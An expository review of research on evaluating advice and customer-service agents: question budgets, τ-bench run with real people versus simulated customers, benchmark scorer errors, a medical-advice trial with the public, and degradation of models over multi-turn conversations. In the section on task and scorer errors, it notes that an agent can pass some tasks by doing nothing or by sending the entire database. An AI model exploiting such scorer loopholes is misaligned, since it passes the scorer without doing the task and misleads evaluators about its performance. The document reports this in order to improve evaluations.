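To decide whether another question is worthwhile, an adviser can compare its cost with the loss it is expected to prevent. Suppose an adviser believes there is a 30% chance that the client will need the money within two years. The adviser is about to recommend a long-term product, a wrong product costs the client 100, and a question costs 5 in time and patience. Then

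expected loss without asking = 0.30 × 100 = 30,

expected loss with asking = 5.

Asking saves 25 on average, assuming the client knows the answer and the adviser can change the recommendation. It stops being worthwhile when the chance that the client needs the money early falls below 5%. Asking also saves less if the client is sometimes wrong. Suppose the client's answer is correct with probability a, whether or not they will need the money early, the adviser follows it, and a wrong product costs 100 in either case. The expected loss with asking is then 100 × (1 − a) + 5. At a = 0.8 this is 25, slightly better than the 30 expected without asking. At a = 0.75 it is 30, so asking gains nothing.

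A question budget makes asking less worthwhile, because each question uses up a chance to ask another. Suppose there is also a 40% chance that the client can't afford a large loss, and that missing this adds a separate penalty of 100. Without a budget, the adviser should ask both questions, for a total penalty of 10. With a budget of one, asking about timing would prevent an expected penalty of 30, but it would add 5 for the question and give up the net 35 that the other question would have saved. The adviser should therefore ask about losses instead and accept a total expected penalty of 35. An agent that doesn't ask about timing here may still know that it lacks information.

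Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, measured the effect of such budgets on eight models in customer-service tasks. The simulated customers gave details only when asked, and the prompt stated the agent's budget. Identity checks and other exchanges that the rules required did not count against the budget. Every other question used one unit of the customer's attention, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to one more if it was avoidable. A language model scored both additions. When two conversations had the same number of questions, human annotators who saw a difference judged the one that used more attention to be more tiring 75% of the time. The table compares each budget with unlimited questions.

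| Question budget | Cut in attention cost | Loss of task reward (points out of 100) | Share of total reward kept | Share of the gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 | 86% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 | 92% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 | 94% | 80% |

The last column is less favorable because agents earned roughly 35 of their 49 points without asking anything. Agents limited to one question kept most of the total reward but only half of what questions had added. Questions beyond a budget of three earned 1.8 points per unit of attention, so a customer who values a unit of attention at more than 1.8 points is better off with that budget.

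The best budget also depends on how well the agent asks questions. In the telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per conversation and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. Unlike the small-model results above, these results include recent frontier models, but they still depend on simulated customers who answer when asked. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues found that the benefits changed with how readily the customers volunteered information.

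### Announced and hidden limits

A harness can announce a limit to the agent or enforce it without warning. In the failing-source experiment, the no-cue condition had a hidden limit of eight actions, and Llama-3.1-8B answered 4 of 300 failing-source questions. When the prompt announced the limit, the model answered 215, but it got only 5.7% right and usually waited until its last action to answer. Counting only unanswered questions would therefore overstate the improvement.

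The prompt that announced the limit also allowed the agent to answer from memory. For Qwen3-32B, this permission alone raised correct answers from 2.7% to 29.0%, and announcing the limit as well raised them to 33.0%. A hidden limit can make an agent look worse than it is if the agent doesn't know that it may guess or that giving no answer counts as failure.

Agents that recognise useless results and keep searching anyway are likely to do the same in deployment, where tools also fail. Llama-3.1-8B still answered only 16 of the 300 questions with a hidden limit of 16 instead of 8, so a short limit doesn't explain the behaviour. The evidence is strongest for small models, but Claude Haiku 4.5 and, to a lesser extent, Claude Sonnet 5 had the same problem.

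An agent's stopping point under an announced limit transfers less well, because the limit partly determines it. If an advice agent asks three questions under an announced limit of three, the firm can't conclude that it needs three, or that it would stop there without the limit. The firm can test this better by giving the agent every fact it needs at the start and then doubling the announced limit. If the agent asks more questions after the change, it is using the limit as a target. The firm can also keep the limit fixed and vary how early the client reveals the deciding fact. An agent that recognises when it knows enough should stop earlier when the fact comes earlier.

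## A customer-service benchmark repeated with real people

The customers in those question-budget tests were simulated, and they gave details when the agent asked. Two teams have measured how much simulation matters by replacing the simulated customers with people. Both used τ-bench, the benchmark with the invented shop and airline, and each kept its agent and scoring the same for people and simulators.

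### What τ-bench was built to measure

Yao and colleagues built τ-bench in 2024 because earlier benchmarks usually gave the agent everything it needed in the first message. In τ-bench, the agent has to get information from a customer while following a company's rules. The first release had 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, with a version of GPT-4 playing the customers. Later versions added other services, including a bank.

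The airline's rules are harder to guess than the shop's. For example, the baggage allowance depends on the customer's membership level and cabin. When Yao and colleagues removed the rules from GPT-4o's instructions, its success rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8% on the airline tasks, but only from 61.2% to 56.8% on the shop tasks. A good shop score is therefore weak evidence that an agent can follow unusual rules, which a bank would need it to do.

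The researchers had rewritten the customers' scripts until only one outcome was correct when a language model played the customer, but a person may read the same instructions differently. The simulated customers were also too easily satisfied; in one conversation, the agent recommended the wrong lamp and the customer accepted it without checking its features. Yao and colleagues argue that real customers also vary in skill and that agents should be able to handle them, but in 2024 they had no conversations with real people to compare with the simulated ones.

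### One agent, 451 people and 31 simulators

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. "Sim2real gap" is a robotics term for the difference between how a system performs in simulation and in the real world. The researchers recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Each participant read a customer's instructions, played that customer in a chat with the agent, and typed a command to stop when the task seemed finished. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, which produced 495 conversations. The researchers then ran the same agent, GPT-5.2, on the same tasks with 31 language models playing the customer.

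The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. It did worse with four models trained specifically to imitate users or human behaviour than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower scores to these four models having difficulty following the instructions. One of the four sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

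The 14-point gap is the largest among the general-purpose simulators, so the typical gap is smaller. However, the researchers used a language model to screen the human conversations and kept only those in which the participant had made a reasonable effort to play the role. In a check on 51 conversations, the screening rejected 6 of the 40 good ones and accepted 2 of the 11 bad ones. Screening makes sense in a role-playing study, but a firm can't screen out careless customers. The agent would probably have done worse if the researchers had kept every conversation.

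### How the simulated customers behaved differently

The most visible difference between people and GPT-4o in the customer role was style. Of the messages people sent, 29.0% were three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs.

Simulated customers also tended to volunteer more information, so the agent rarely had to work out what was missing. In one shop task, the customer wanted to return an air purifier, and the agent asked for a name, a ZIP code and, if possible, an order number. The human participant typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273", and when the agent later asked him to identify the order, he said he was not sure. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the name and ZIP code in a full sentence and added, without being asked again, that it didn't remember the order number. It finished in three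 turns, while the participant took eight. UserLM-8B, one of the specially trained simulators, included 4.8 names, numbers or similar identifiers per message, compared with 2.6 for people.

The third difference was in how customers expressed doubt and asked for clarification. GPT-4o sounded uncertain in 14.6% of its messages, twice the human rate of 7.3%. When it played a customer exchanging a luggage set, it wrote that it might be "cursed with bad luck today". The participant with the same task asked whether the exchange was possible. UserLM-8B, by contrast, used words of certainty in 10.6% of its messages, compared with 1.0% for people.

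People and simulators also reacted differently when a conversation went wrong. In an airline task about a trip from New York to Chicago, the agent found the wrong booking, and the participant repeated "Wrong reservation" without explaining further. When the agent told GPT-4o that a booking was for a different trip, GPT-4o apologised and asked for three bags to be added to that booking anyway. GPT-4o changed its plan or proposed an alternative in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% of people's messages. This last comparison is less certain than the others because Zhou and colleagues counted words such as "instead" in all messages, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake.

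### An index of how closely simulators resemble people

The researchers combined these differences into a User-Sim Index. For each behaviour, they compared its rate among simulated customers, M, with its rate among people, H:

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H).

A behaviour scores 100 when the two rates are equal. GPT-4o's politeness scores 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48, and its short messages score only 7. The score for each of the four differences above is the average of the scores for the relevant behaviours.

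The index has two more components. One measures how closely the agent's success rates with a simulator match its success rates with people. Zhou and colleagues divided the tasks into five levels of difficulty, found the gap between the two rates at each level, and averaged the sizes of the gaps. The other component measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's ratings. The index is the unweighted average of all six scores.

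Comparing one group of participants with another gave an index of 92.7. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, reached 76.0. More capable models were often no better at playing customers. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7.

A firm that wants to predict its agent's success rate shouldn't choose a simulator by this index alone. Claude 3.7 Sonnet didn't sound much like a customer, and its index was only 60.3. But when it simulated the customer, the agent's success rates differed from those with people by 8.1 points on average, about as much as the rates from different groups of people differed from each other. It was at least as good a guide to the agent's success rate as DeepSeek-V3.1, for which the average difference was 11.9 points.

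For 16 of the 31 simulators, the gaps at each level averaged 12.3 points or less. The overall gap can't be larger than that average, so the agent's overall success rate with each of these simulators was within 12.3 points of its rate with people, a smaller difference than the 14-point gap.

Zhou and colleagues also tried to make a GPT-5-mini simulator more realistic by instructing it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask for clarification, push back and show frustration after errors. They compared this version with one using the original instructions on 50 tasks.

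| Measure | People | Standard instructions | Revised instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of the customer's words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages containing a dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Messages changing the plan | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Average gap in success rate from people | – | 18 points | 29 points |
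| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The revised simulated customer was less polite and held back a little more, but it became too uncertain, and the agent's success rates moved further from its rates with real people. This test used one set of instructions for one model, so better instructions might work. Still, it shows that a simulator can become more realistic in the ways a developer tracks while becoming less useful for predicting success.

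### Disagreements between people and the scorer

After each conversation, the participants reported whether the agent had completed the task. They judged 70.6% of the episodes that scored 0 to be successful, and 33% of those that scored 1 to be unsuccessful or only partly successful, so they were no more likely to report success when the agent scored 1 than when it scored 0. The overall success rate implies that 180 episodes scored 0 and 315 scored 1. Participants therefore disagreed with about 127 of the 0 scores and 104 of the 1 scores, or 47% of all scores.

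Some of these differences aren't real disagreements. Survey respondents could answer that the task had failed because of a policy the agent had clearly explained, and 81% of the episodes with this answer scored 1. In those cases the customers were right that they hadn't got what they wanted, and the agent was probably right to refuse. Some of the 104 may be refusals of this kind.

The 127 episodes in which the customer was satisfied but the agent failed are harder to interpret. The agent may have exchanged the wrong item without the customer realising, or granted something that policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The failing score is correct in both cases. Participants had little reason to notice a policy violation because they were working from the customer's instructions.

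A participant might instead have strayed from the instructions, for example by choosing a different flight, and the agent might have booked what she asked for. The scorer would still fail the episode, because it compares the database with the outcome in the original instructions. Zhou and colleagues count these episodes without sorting them by cause. Someone who knows the policies could review a sample of the 127 and estimate how many were the agent's fault.

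Until then, neither verdict is a good substitute for the other. The policy and the records are better evidence of whether the agent did something it was allowed to do, while the customer is the better judge of whether it was clear, quick and pleasant to deal with. Participants rated the agent nearly the same on every question whether it had passed or failed, so the score contains almost no information about their experience. The distinction is especially important in financial advice, where a client can be delighted with a fund that is far too risky for her.

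Language models can't easily replace people as raters. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did, on a scale with a range of 2. It also overestimated people's willingness to use the agent again by 0.83 points, on a scale with a range of 4. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the task was complete.

### Errors in the tasks and the scorer

The reference answer is sometimes wrong. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a τ²-bench task in which a customer cancels two reservations and asks for the total cost of her other upcoming flights. The agent correctly answered $708, but it failed the task because the reference answer was $1,628, which included reservations the customer had asked to cancel.

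In other tasks, the policy allows more than one answer. In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao (2026) found seven such tasks among the 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench. In two of them, the policy tells the agent to offer compensation after confirming the facts and "changing or cancelling" the reservation. Agents consistently took this to mean that a customer who keeps her booking gets no compensation, but the reference answer awards it. Three models passed only 1 of their 24 attempts at these two tasks.

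Such tasks can distort comparisons between agents. GPT-5 succeeded on 32.1% of attempts at the seven tasks and 64.5% of attempts at the rest, while the other two models scored only about 5 points lower on the seven than on the rest. Removing the seven tasks increased GPT-5's lead over Kimi K2 Thinking from 12.5 to 16.2 points. Which readings of a policy are defensible is partly a matter of judgment, and seven tasks is a small sample. However, the next version of the benchmark, τ³-bench, independently revised all seven, changing the individual tasks but not the policy. As a result, two tasks now have opposite answers on whether a customer with a basic ticket may upgrade it in order to change the flight.

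The scorer can also be too lenient. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent can pass 6% of the shop tasks, and a much larger share of the airline tasks, by doing nothing. An agent could pass a further 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the shop tasks by sending the customer the entire database, because the scorer only checks whether the required text appears somewhere.

The simulator is a further source of error. Barres and colleagues found simulator mistakes in nearly half of the shop and airline conversations they checked, but in only 16% of the newer phone-support conversations. Better design can therefore reduce the problem, though 6% of the phone-support conversations still contained a mistake that made the task impossible.

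Rebuilding the harness so that people can take part also risks introducing the scoring fault that Chen discovered. That fault greatly inflated success rates, and there is no sign of it in the 63.6% that Zhou and colleagues report.

People and simulators worked on the same tasks with the same scorer, so wrong reference answers should lower both success rates and change the gap between them relatively little. But wrong reference answers directly increase the number of cases where the customer was satisfied and the scorer recorded a failure, and they may account for a good part of those cases.

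### Differences between groups of customers

A simulator that matched the average participant could still match particular groups poorly. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested this on 18 of the shop tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. To select the tasks, they ran every shop task five times with GPT-4o also playing the customer, then chose three tasks at each of the six possible success rates, from 0 out of 5 to 5 out of 5. The agent's average success rate with simulated customers on these tasks was therefore 50%.

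Participants came from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and each completed four tasks. In the United States, the researchers recruited White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary, in three age groups. Each group had about 40 people, except the oldest group of African American Vernacular English speakers, which had 22. The researchers removed names and personality descriptions from the instructions so that participants would write naturally. The last column below shows an average gap across levels of difficulty, a measure that Zhou and colleagues later adapted for their index.

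| Group | Age | Success with people | Average gap from simulated customers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| Standard American English | 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 |
| Standard American English | 55+ | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| African American Vernacular English | 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| African American Vernacular English | 35–54 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| African American Vernacular English | 55+ | 33.4% | 20.5 |
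| India | 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya | 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria | 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

Across all ages, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. A difference this large would very rarely arise by chance. They recruited by race and dialect together, so they can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups. The differences between countries were small enough to be due to chance.

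The 50.6% nearly matches the 50% with simulated customers only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Among all American participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never completed with simulated customers, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had completed in three of five simulated runs.

The way the researchers chose the tasks may explain part of the first result. A task that the agent can complete 20% of the time has about a one in three chance of five straight failures, so some tasks in the hardest group were probably easier than they looked. The second result is more convincing. GPT-4o averaged 67.8% over all the shop tasks, so if chance affected the results for the tasks at 60%, their true success rate was more likely above 60% than below it.

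Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real people to see who was responsible. With simulated customers, the agent alone caused 48.9% of the failures and the customer 40.0%. With people, the agent caused 24.5% and the customer 62.2%, for example by misunderstanding the task or doing only part of it. A developer who studied only simulated failures would therefore spend too much time on the agent's mistakes and too little on helping it notice a confused customer.

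Changing the simulator's instructions narrowed the gap for some groups and widened it for others. When the researchers told it to be less polite, the average gap shrank by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and 6.2 for Indian participants, but grew by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulator an Indian name and city reduced the gap for Indian participants by 7.9 points, while a Kenyan name and city increased the gap for Kenyan participants by 8.6. These figures are uncertain because the researchers sorted the tasks by difficulty again after each change. A task with a true success rate of 50% would land on a different difficulty level about three times in four if they repeated the five runs with the same instructions.

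### Whether simulators can still rank agents

Both studies used paid participants who pretended to be customers. The participants had written instructions specifying what they wanted and which compromises they would accept, whereas many real customers work this out during the conversation. That probably made the task easier for the agent. But the participants had no money at stake, and someone spending her own savings might read the agent's messages more carefully. It is therefore unclear whether the agent would succeed more or less often with real customers. A firm with live customers, such as the bank Nubank, can compare them directly with simulated ones.

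Simulated customers can also mislead developers who only want to know which agent is better. The ranking would still be right if simulated customers raised every agent's score equally, but agents differ in how well they ask questions, and an agent that rarely asks benefits more from customers who volunteer everything.

Neither study can settle this, because each tested only one agent with people. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, and the ranking of five simulators barely changed. That is evidence about which simulators resemble people, but no people talked to the second agent. The closest evidence they cite is Dou and colleagues' (2025) comparison of 18 maths and writing assistants, in which simulators with user profiles agreed better with human evaluations. That result may not hold for agents that use tools and must follow a company's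 policy.

Comparisons between agents are unreliable if the agents faced different customer simulators. Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate across all the shop tasks was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a difference of almost 9 points.

Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing many agents with simulators, then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people to see whether the ranking holds. The closer the agents are in performance, the larger that set must be. If both succeed about 64% of the time and conversations are independent, a firm needs about 740 human conversations per agent for a difference of 5 percentage points to be twice its standard error. For a difference of 15 points, it needs about 80 per agent. A firm can therefore use a small human study to confirm a large lead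 in simulation, but not to determine which of two similar agents would serve its customers better.

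## A trial of medical advice with members of the public

In the τ-bench studies, the agent registered the return or changed the booking itself. When an agent gives advice instead, the person who receives it has to understand it and decide what to do. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in medicine in a trial reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*). They gave the same scenarios to language models alone, to simulated patients using those models, and to real people using them.

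### How the trial worked

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care for each. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. The cause is a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. The scenarios also contained irrelevant details about the patient's life and medical history, so participants had to work out which details mattered. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each set of symptoms.

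Between August and October 2024, Bean and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Of these, 340 people used GPT-4o, 343 used Llama 3, and 314 used Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group of 301 could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Participants completed up to two scenarios each, giving 600 responses per group. Those using a model could send it as many messages as they liked.

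Participants then answered two questions. One asked which of five options the patient needed, ranging from self-care to an ambulance. The other asked for all the medical conditions relevant to that choice, and an answer counted as correct if it named at least one condition on the doctors' list.

To test the models alone, the researchers gave them the full text of each scenario and the same two questions. In the simulations, GPT-4o played the patient in ten conversations for each combination of model and scenario.

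| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | up to about 48% | about 43% |

The control group's figures are estimates. Bean and colleagues report that its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people using the models, which implies that 48% of the control group, or slightly less, named one. The overall success rate for choosing the level of care was 43.0%, compared with 20% for guessing, and the control group did not differ significantly from any of the others. People in all four groups tended to underestimate how serious the situation was.

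The models therefore made people worse at naming conditions and no better at deciding where to go for help. But the fall from 94.9% to under 34.5% may exaggerate the problem. Wrong conditions carried no penalty, so longer lists were more likely to be marked correct, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The level of care is a fairer comparison because each answer was a single option. That drop was much smaller, and for Llama 3, which got only 48.8% right by itself, it could have been due to chance.

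### Where the right answer was lost

Bean and colleagues read 30 randomly chosen conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information needed to identify the condition. Seven of those 16 participants mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model. In a conversation about gallstones, the participant never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

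Two conversations with GPT-4o about the headache scenario show how much one missing fact can matter. According to a Reuters story reprinted as Newsmax's *Study* (2026), both participants described the same symptoms, but the one who called the headache "terrible" was told to lie down in a dark room, while the one who called it the "worst headache ever" was told to go to hospital. Bean and colleagues note that only one of them mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, so the model may be less sensitive to wording than the different advice suggests. A doctor would have asked how the headache started, and GPT-4o could have done so too.

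People may also tell a machine less than they would tell a doctor. *Study Reveals Dangerous Flaw in AI Symptom Checkers* (Bartsch, 2026) describes an experiment in which 500 people wrote symptom reports for what they believed was either a chatbot or a doctor. The reports for the chatbot were about 10% shorter and less useful for judging urgency.

The models also made mistakes. In two of the 30 conversations, a model started with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones when the participant gave more details. In two others, it focused on a single unimportant term, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model recommended calling Australia's emergency number. Even so, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% to 73.2% of all conversations, depending on the model.

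Participants often failed to use these correct suggestions. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of the suggestions were correct. Of the conditions participants listed in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, barely better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. Someone who copied everything the model suggested would have named a relevant condition about 69% of the time, twice as often as participants did.

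A rough calculation shows which loss mattered more. Leave aside people who named a relevant condition that the model hadn't mentioned. Then

share of people who name a relevant condition = share of conversations in which the model mentions one × share of those people who keep it.

The first share on the right averages 68.6% and the result is under 34.5%, so people kept a relevant condition at most about half the time. If better questioning had raised the first share to the 94.9% that the models achieved with the full scenario, and people had still kept only half, about 48% would have named a relevant condition. That is roughly the same as the control group, so better questions alone would probably not have beaten an ordinary internet search.

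### How well exams and simulated patients predicted the results

Developers often test a model's medical knowledge with MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios and compared each model's score with the results of the people who used it. The model's exam score was higher in 56 of 60 comparisons. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly.

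The exam scores were also poor predictors of which scenarios people would find difficult. This may be partly because some scores came from very few questions, such as six on tinnitus and ten on subarachnoid haemorrhage. Scores based on so few questions vary a lot by chance, which hides any relationship. But chance variation doesn't explain why the exam scores were so much higher.

On average, simulated patients' results were closer to those of real people, but only for naming conditions. In choosing the level of care, simulated patients did about as well as the models alone, so the simulation reproduced none of the drop seen with real people. Simulated patients also varied much less than real people given the same scenario and model. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did.

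The simulated results were also a poor guide to which scenarios were hard. In scenarios where simulated patients using GPT-4o scored 10 points higher on the level of care, real people scored only about 3 points higher. The relationship was about as weak for Llama 3 and weaker for Command R+, where it could easily have been due to chance. For naming conditions, there was no relationship. A developer who used these simulations to find the scenarios that needed work would often have picked the wrong ones.

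### How far the result applies to newer models and real patients

All three models date from 2024, and none was designed as a medical product. An OpenAI spokesperson, citing internal data, told reporters that the company's current models are much better at health questions, according to CNA Lifestyle's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*. A doctor who worked on the trial writes in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that newer versions have not solved the problem, and that studies of them point to the same difficulties.

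Some newer studies tested models answering alone. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* compared 16 ChatGPT models on 45 written cases. The best model chose the right level of care 78% of the time, but newer models were not better overall. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer product that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The product recommended too little care in 52% of emergencies, although it handled strokes and severe allergic reactions correctly.

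Advisory Board (2026) reports OpenAI's objection that the test did not reflect normal use, because people are supposed to give ChatGPT Health more context through follow-up questions. The objection is reasonable for a test built on written cases. But people in Bean and colleagues' trial could ask as many follow-up questions as they liked, and the results were still poor. Only a trial with people using ChatGPT Health, the newer product, could show whether conversation improves its results.

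Like the paid customers in the τ-bench studies, the participants in Bean and colleagues' trial were acting out a scenario, so it is unclear whether real patients would do better or worse. A real patient has no written description of the symptoms but can feel where the pain is.

### Trials that found a benefit

A larger trial in China found that an AI tool did help. *الـ AI يتفوق على محركات البحث في تشخيص أمراض الجهاز التنفسي*, a report in the Saudi newspaper Okaz, describes the study, which ran from April to June 2025 with 2,400 adults without medical training. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either an ordinary web search or LungDiag, a chatbot that combines GPT-4o with specialist knowledge about lung and airway diseases. The main analysis covered 2,176 of them.

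| Measure | LungDiag | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers overall | 70.0% | 55.4% |
| Correct diagnosis | 81.2% | 54.5% |
| Correct level of care | 53.4% | 47.1% |
| High-priority cases recognised | 85.6% | 80.9% |
| Other cases correctly ruled out | 62.1% | 56.0% |
| Median time taken | 527 seconds | 461 seconds |

LungDiag used the same underlying model as one of the groups in Bean and colleagues' trial, so a newer model can't explain the better result. The specialist knowledge and the narrower range of diseases may have helped. The researchers switched off AI features in the control group's search engines, which made the comparison cleaner but less like the searches people do now. Again, the gain was much larger for diagnosis than for the level of care, and the cases were invented.

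*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) studied people with real symptoms. Through the Fitbit app, 13,917 users talked to one of five randomly assigned versions of an agent built on Google's Gemini models. One version let the user lead the conversation. The other four interviewed the user, either with standard medical questions or with questions the agent chose itself. Diagnoses from these four were on average 28% more accurate than those from the user-led version. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the standard questions and the agent's own.

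This is good evidence that an agent can recover facts that people leave out, which was the first problem in Bean and colleagues' conversations. It doesn't address the second problem, because Breda and colleagues counted a diagnosis as accurate if it was among the agent's five suggestions, and did not measure which suggestion the user believed or what the user did next. They also had a doctor's diagnosis to compare against for only 1,228 users, about 9% of the total, and relied on those users to report it correctly.

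There is less evidence from clinics. Basu (2026) writes that most evaluations of medical language models still take place in simulated settings and that evidence from live care remains scarce. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a study at one hospital in which doctors watched every conversation. They never had to stop a conversation for the safety reasons set in advance, but they corrected or added to as many as six. The absence of safety stops in 98 conversations is weak evidence of safety, and the study had no comparison group.

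Another Chinese trial could help explain why results differ. Syfrah (2025), a website that copies trial registrations, lists a completed study of 6,360 people who used either DeepSeek or a search engine, but gives no results. Participants answered before and after using their tool, so the researchers can see whose decisions improved and whose got worse. However, the study excluded DeepSeek users who finished in under six minutes, but search users only if they finished in under three. This may favour DeepSeek, because it removed more of the hurried participants from that group.

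### What carries over to financial advice

Someone choosing an investment with an agent's help is in a similar position to the participants in these trials. She may leave out a crucial fact, as one participant did by not mentioning that the headache was sudden, and she must pick out the right part of the answer and act on it. If the agent suggested one suitable fund and two unsuitable ones, a scorer that searched the conversation for the suitable fund would record a success even if she bought one of the others.

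A test of a financial agent should therefore score the client's final decision as well as the agent's advice. It also needs a control group that uses whatever clients would otherwise use. Without a control group, Bean and colleagues would have known that fewer than half of people using a model chose the right care, but not that an ordinary search worked just as well. Asking clients whether they liked the agent can't replace these measurements. Bean and colleagues found that participants who used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend language models for medical purposes, even though they had made no better decisions.

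Other features of the medical trials don't carry over to financial advice. Three doctors could agree on one right level of care for each scenario, but two clients with identical finances may need different investments because one is more willing to take risk. A medical chatbot usually has to rely on the patient's description of their symptoms, whereas a bank can look up balances and past transactions. This should make it easier to recover some facts the client leaves out, though not the client's plans.

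Medical and investment decisions also differ in timing. A patient with a bleed around the brain may have only hours to get help, while most clients can reread investment advice or ask someone else before deciding. But a patient who chooses the wrong care often gets visibly worse, whereas a client with an unsuitable fund may not notice until the market falls years later.

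## A simulated investor who reveals details only when asked

Participants in the medical trial often mentioned an important symptom late or not at all. An agent that never learns a fact has a different problem from one that learns it in the fifth message, after settling on an answer. Researchers can isolate the effect of late facts by giving a model the same facts in every run and changing only whether they arrive in one message or several.

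### The same instructions in one message or several

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues ran this comparison in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), using 15 models and 600 instructions from existing benchmarks for programming, database queries, tool use, maths and writing. In one maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to reach 60. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then adds at most one fact per message. The model can answer at any point. The conversation ends when the model answers correctly or the user has no facts left, so a model can give several wrong answers and still pass.

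When the models received all the pieces as a list in one message, they scored 95% as high as with the original instruction, so splitting it had lost little information. They scored 39% lower than with the original when the pieces arrived one at a time. The researchers also tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with fewer, larger pieces, and both became less reliable even when the instruction was split across only two messages.

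Each model attempted each instruction ten times. When the facts came piecemeal, scores in the best runs (the 90th percentile) fell by only 16%, but the gap between the best and worst runs (the 90th and 10th percentiles) more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. The models could still do most of the tasks, but their success in any one conversation depended heavily on chance.

Laban and colleagues found that models tended to answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and rely on those answers when new facts arrived. Repeating every fact in a final message raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1% to 76.6%, but the model scored 93.0% when given them all at the start, so the earlier exchange must have lowered its score. An advice agent might avoid some of this loss by collecting the client's facts first, then passing them to a fresh copy of the model in one message.

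### Whether newer models have closed the gap

Laban's team later tested models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python programming.

*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted 414 of the original tasks and tested eight models, including several recent ones. The table shows the percentage of tasks that four of these models solved, first with everything in one message and then with one piece at a time.

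| Model | Programming | Maths | Database queries | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96 → 93 | 95 → 77 | 94 → 43 | 87 → 41 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99 → 99 | 97 → 73 | 99 → 42 | 98 → 38 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98 → 95 | 98 → 56 | 93 → 36 | 94 → 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97 → 88 | 95 → 65 | 94 → 42 | 95 → 51 |

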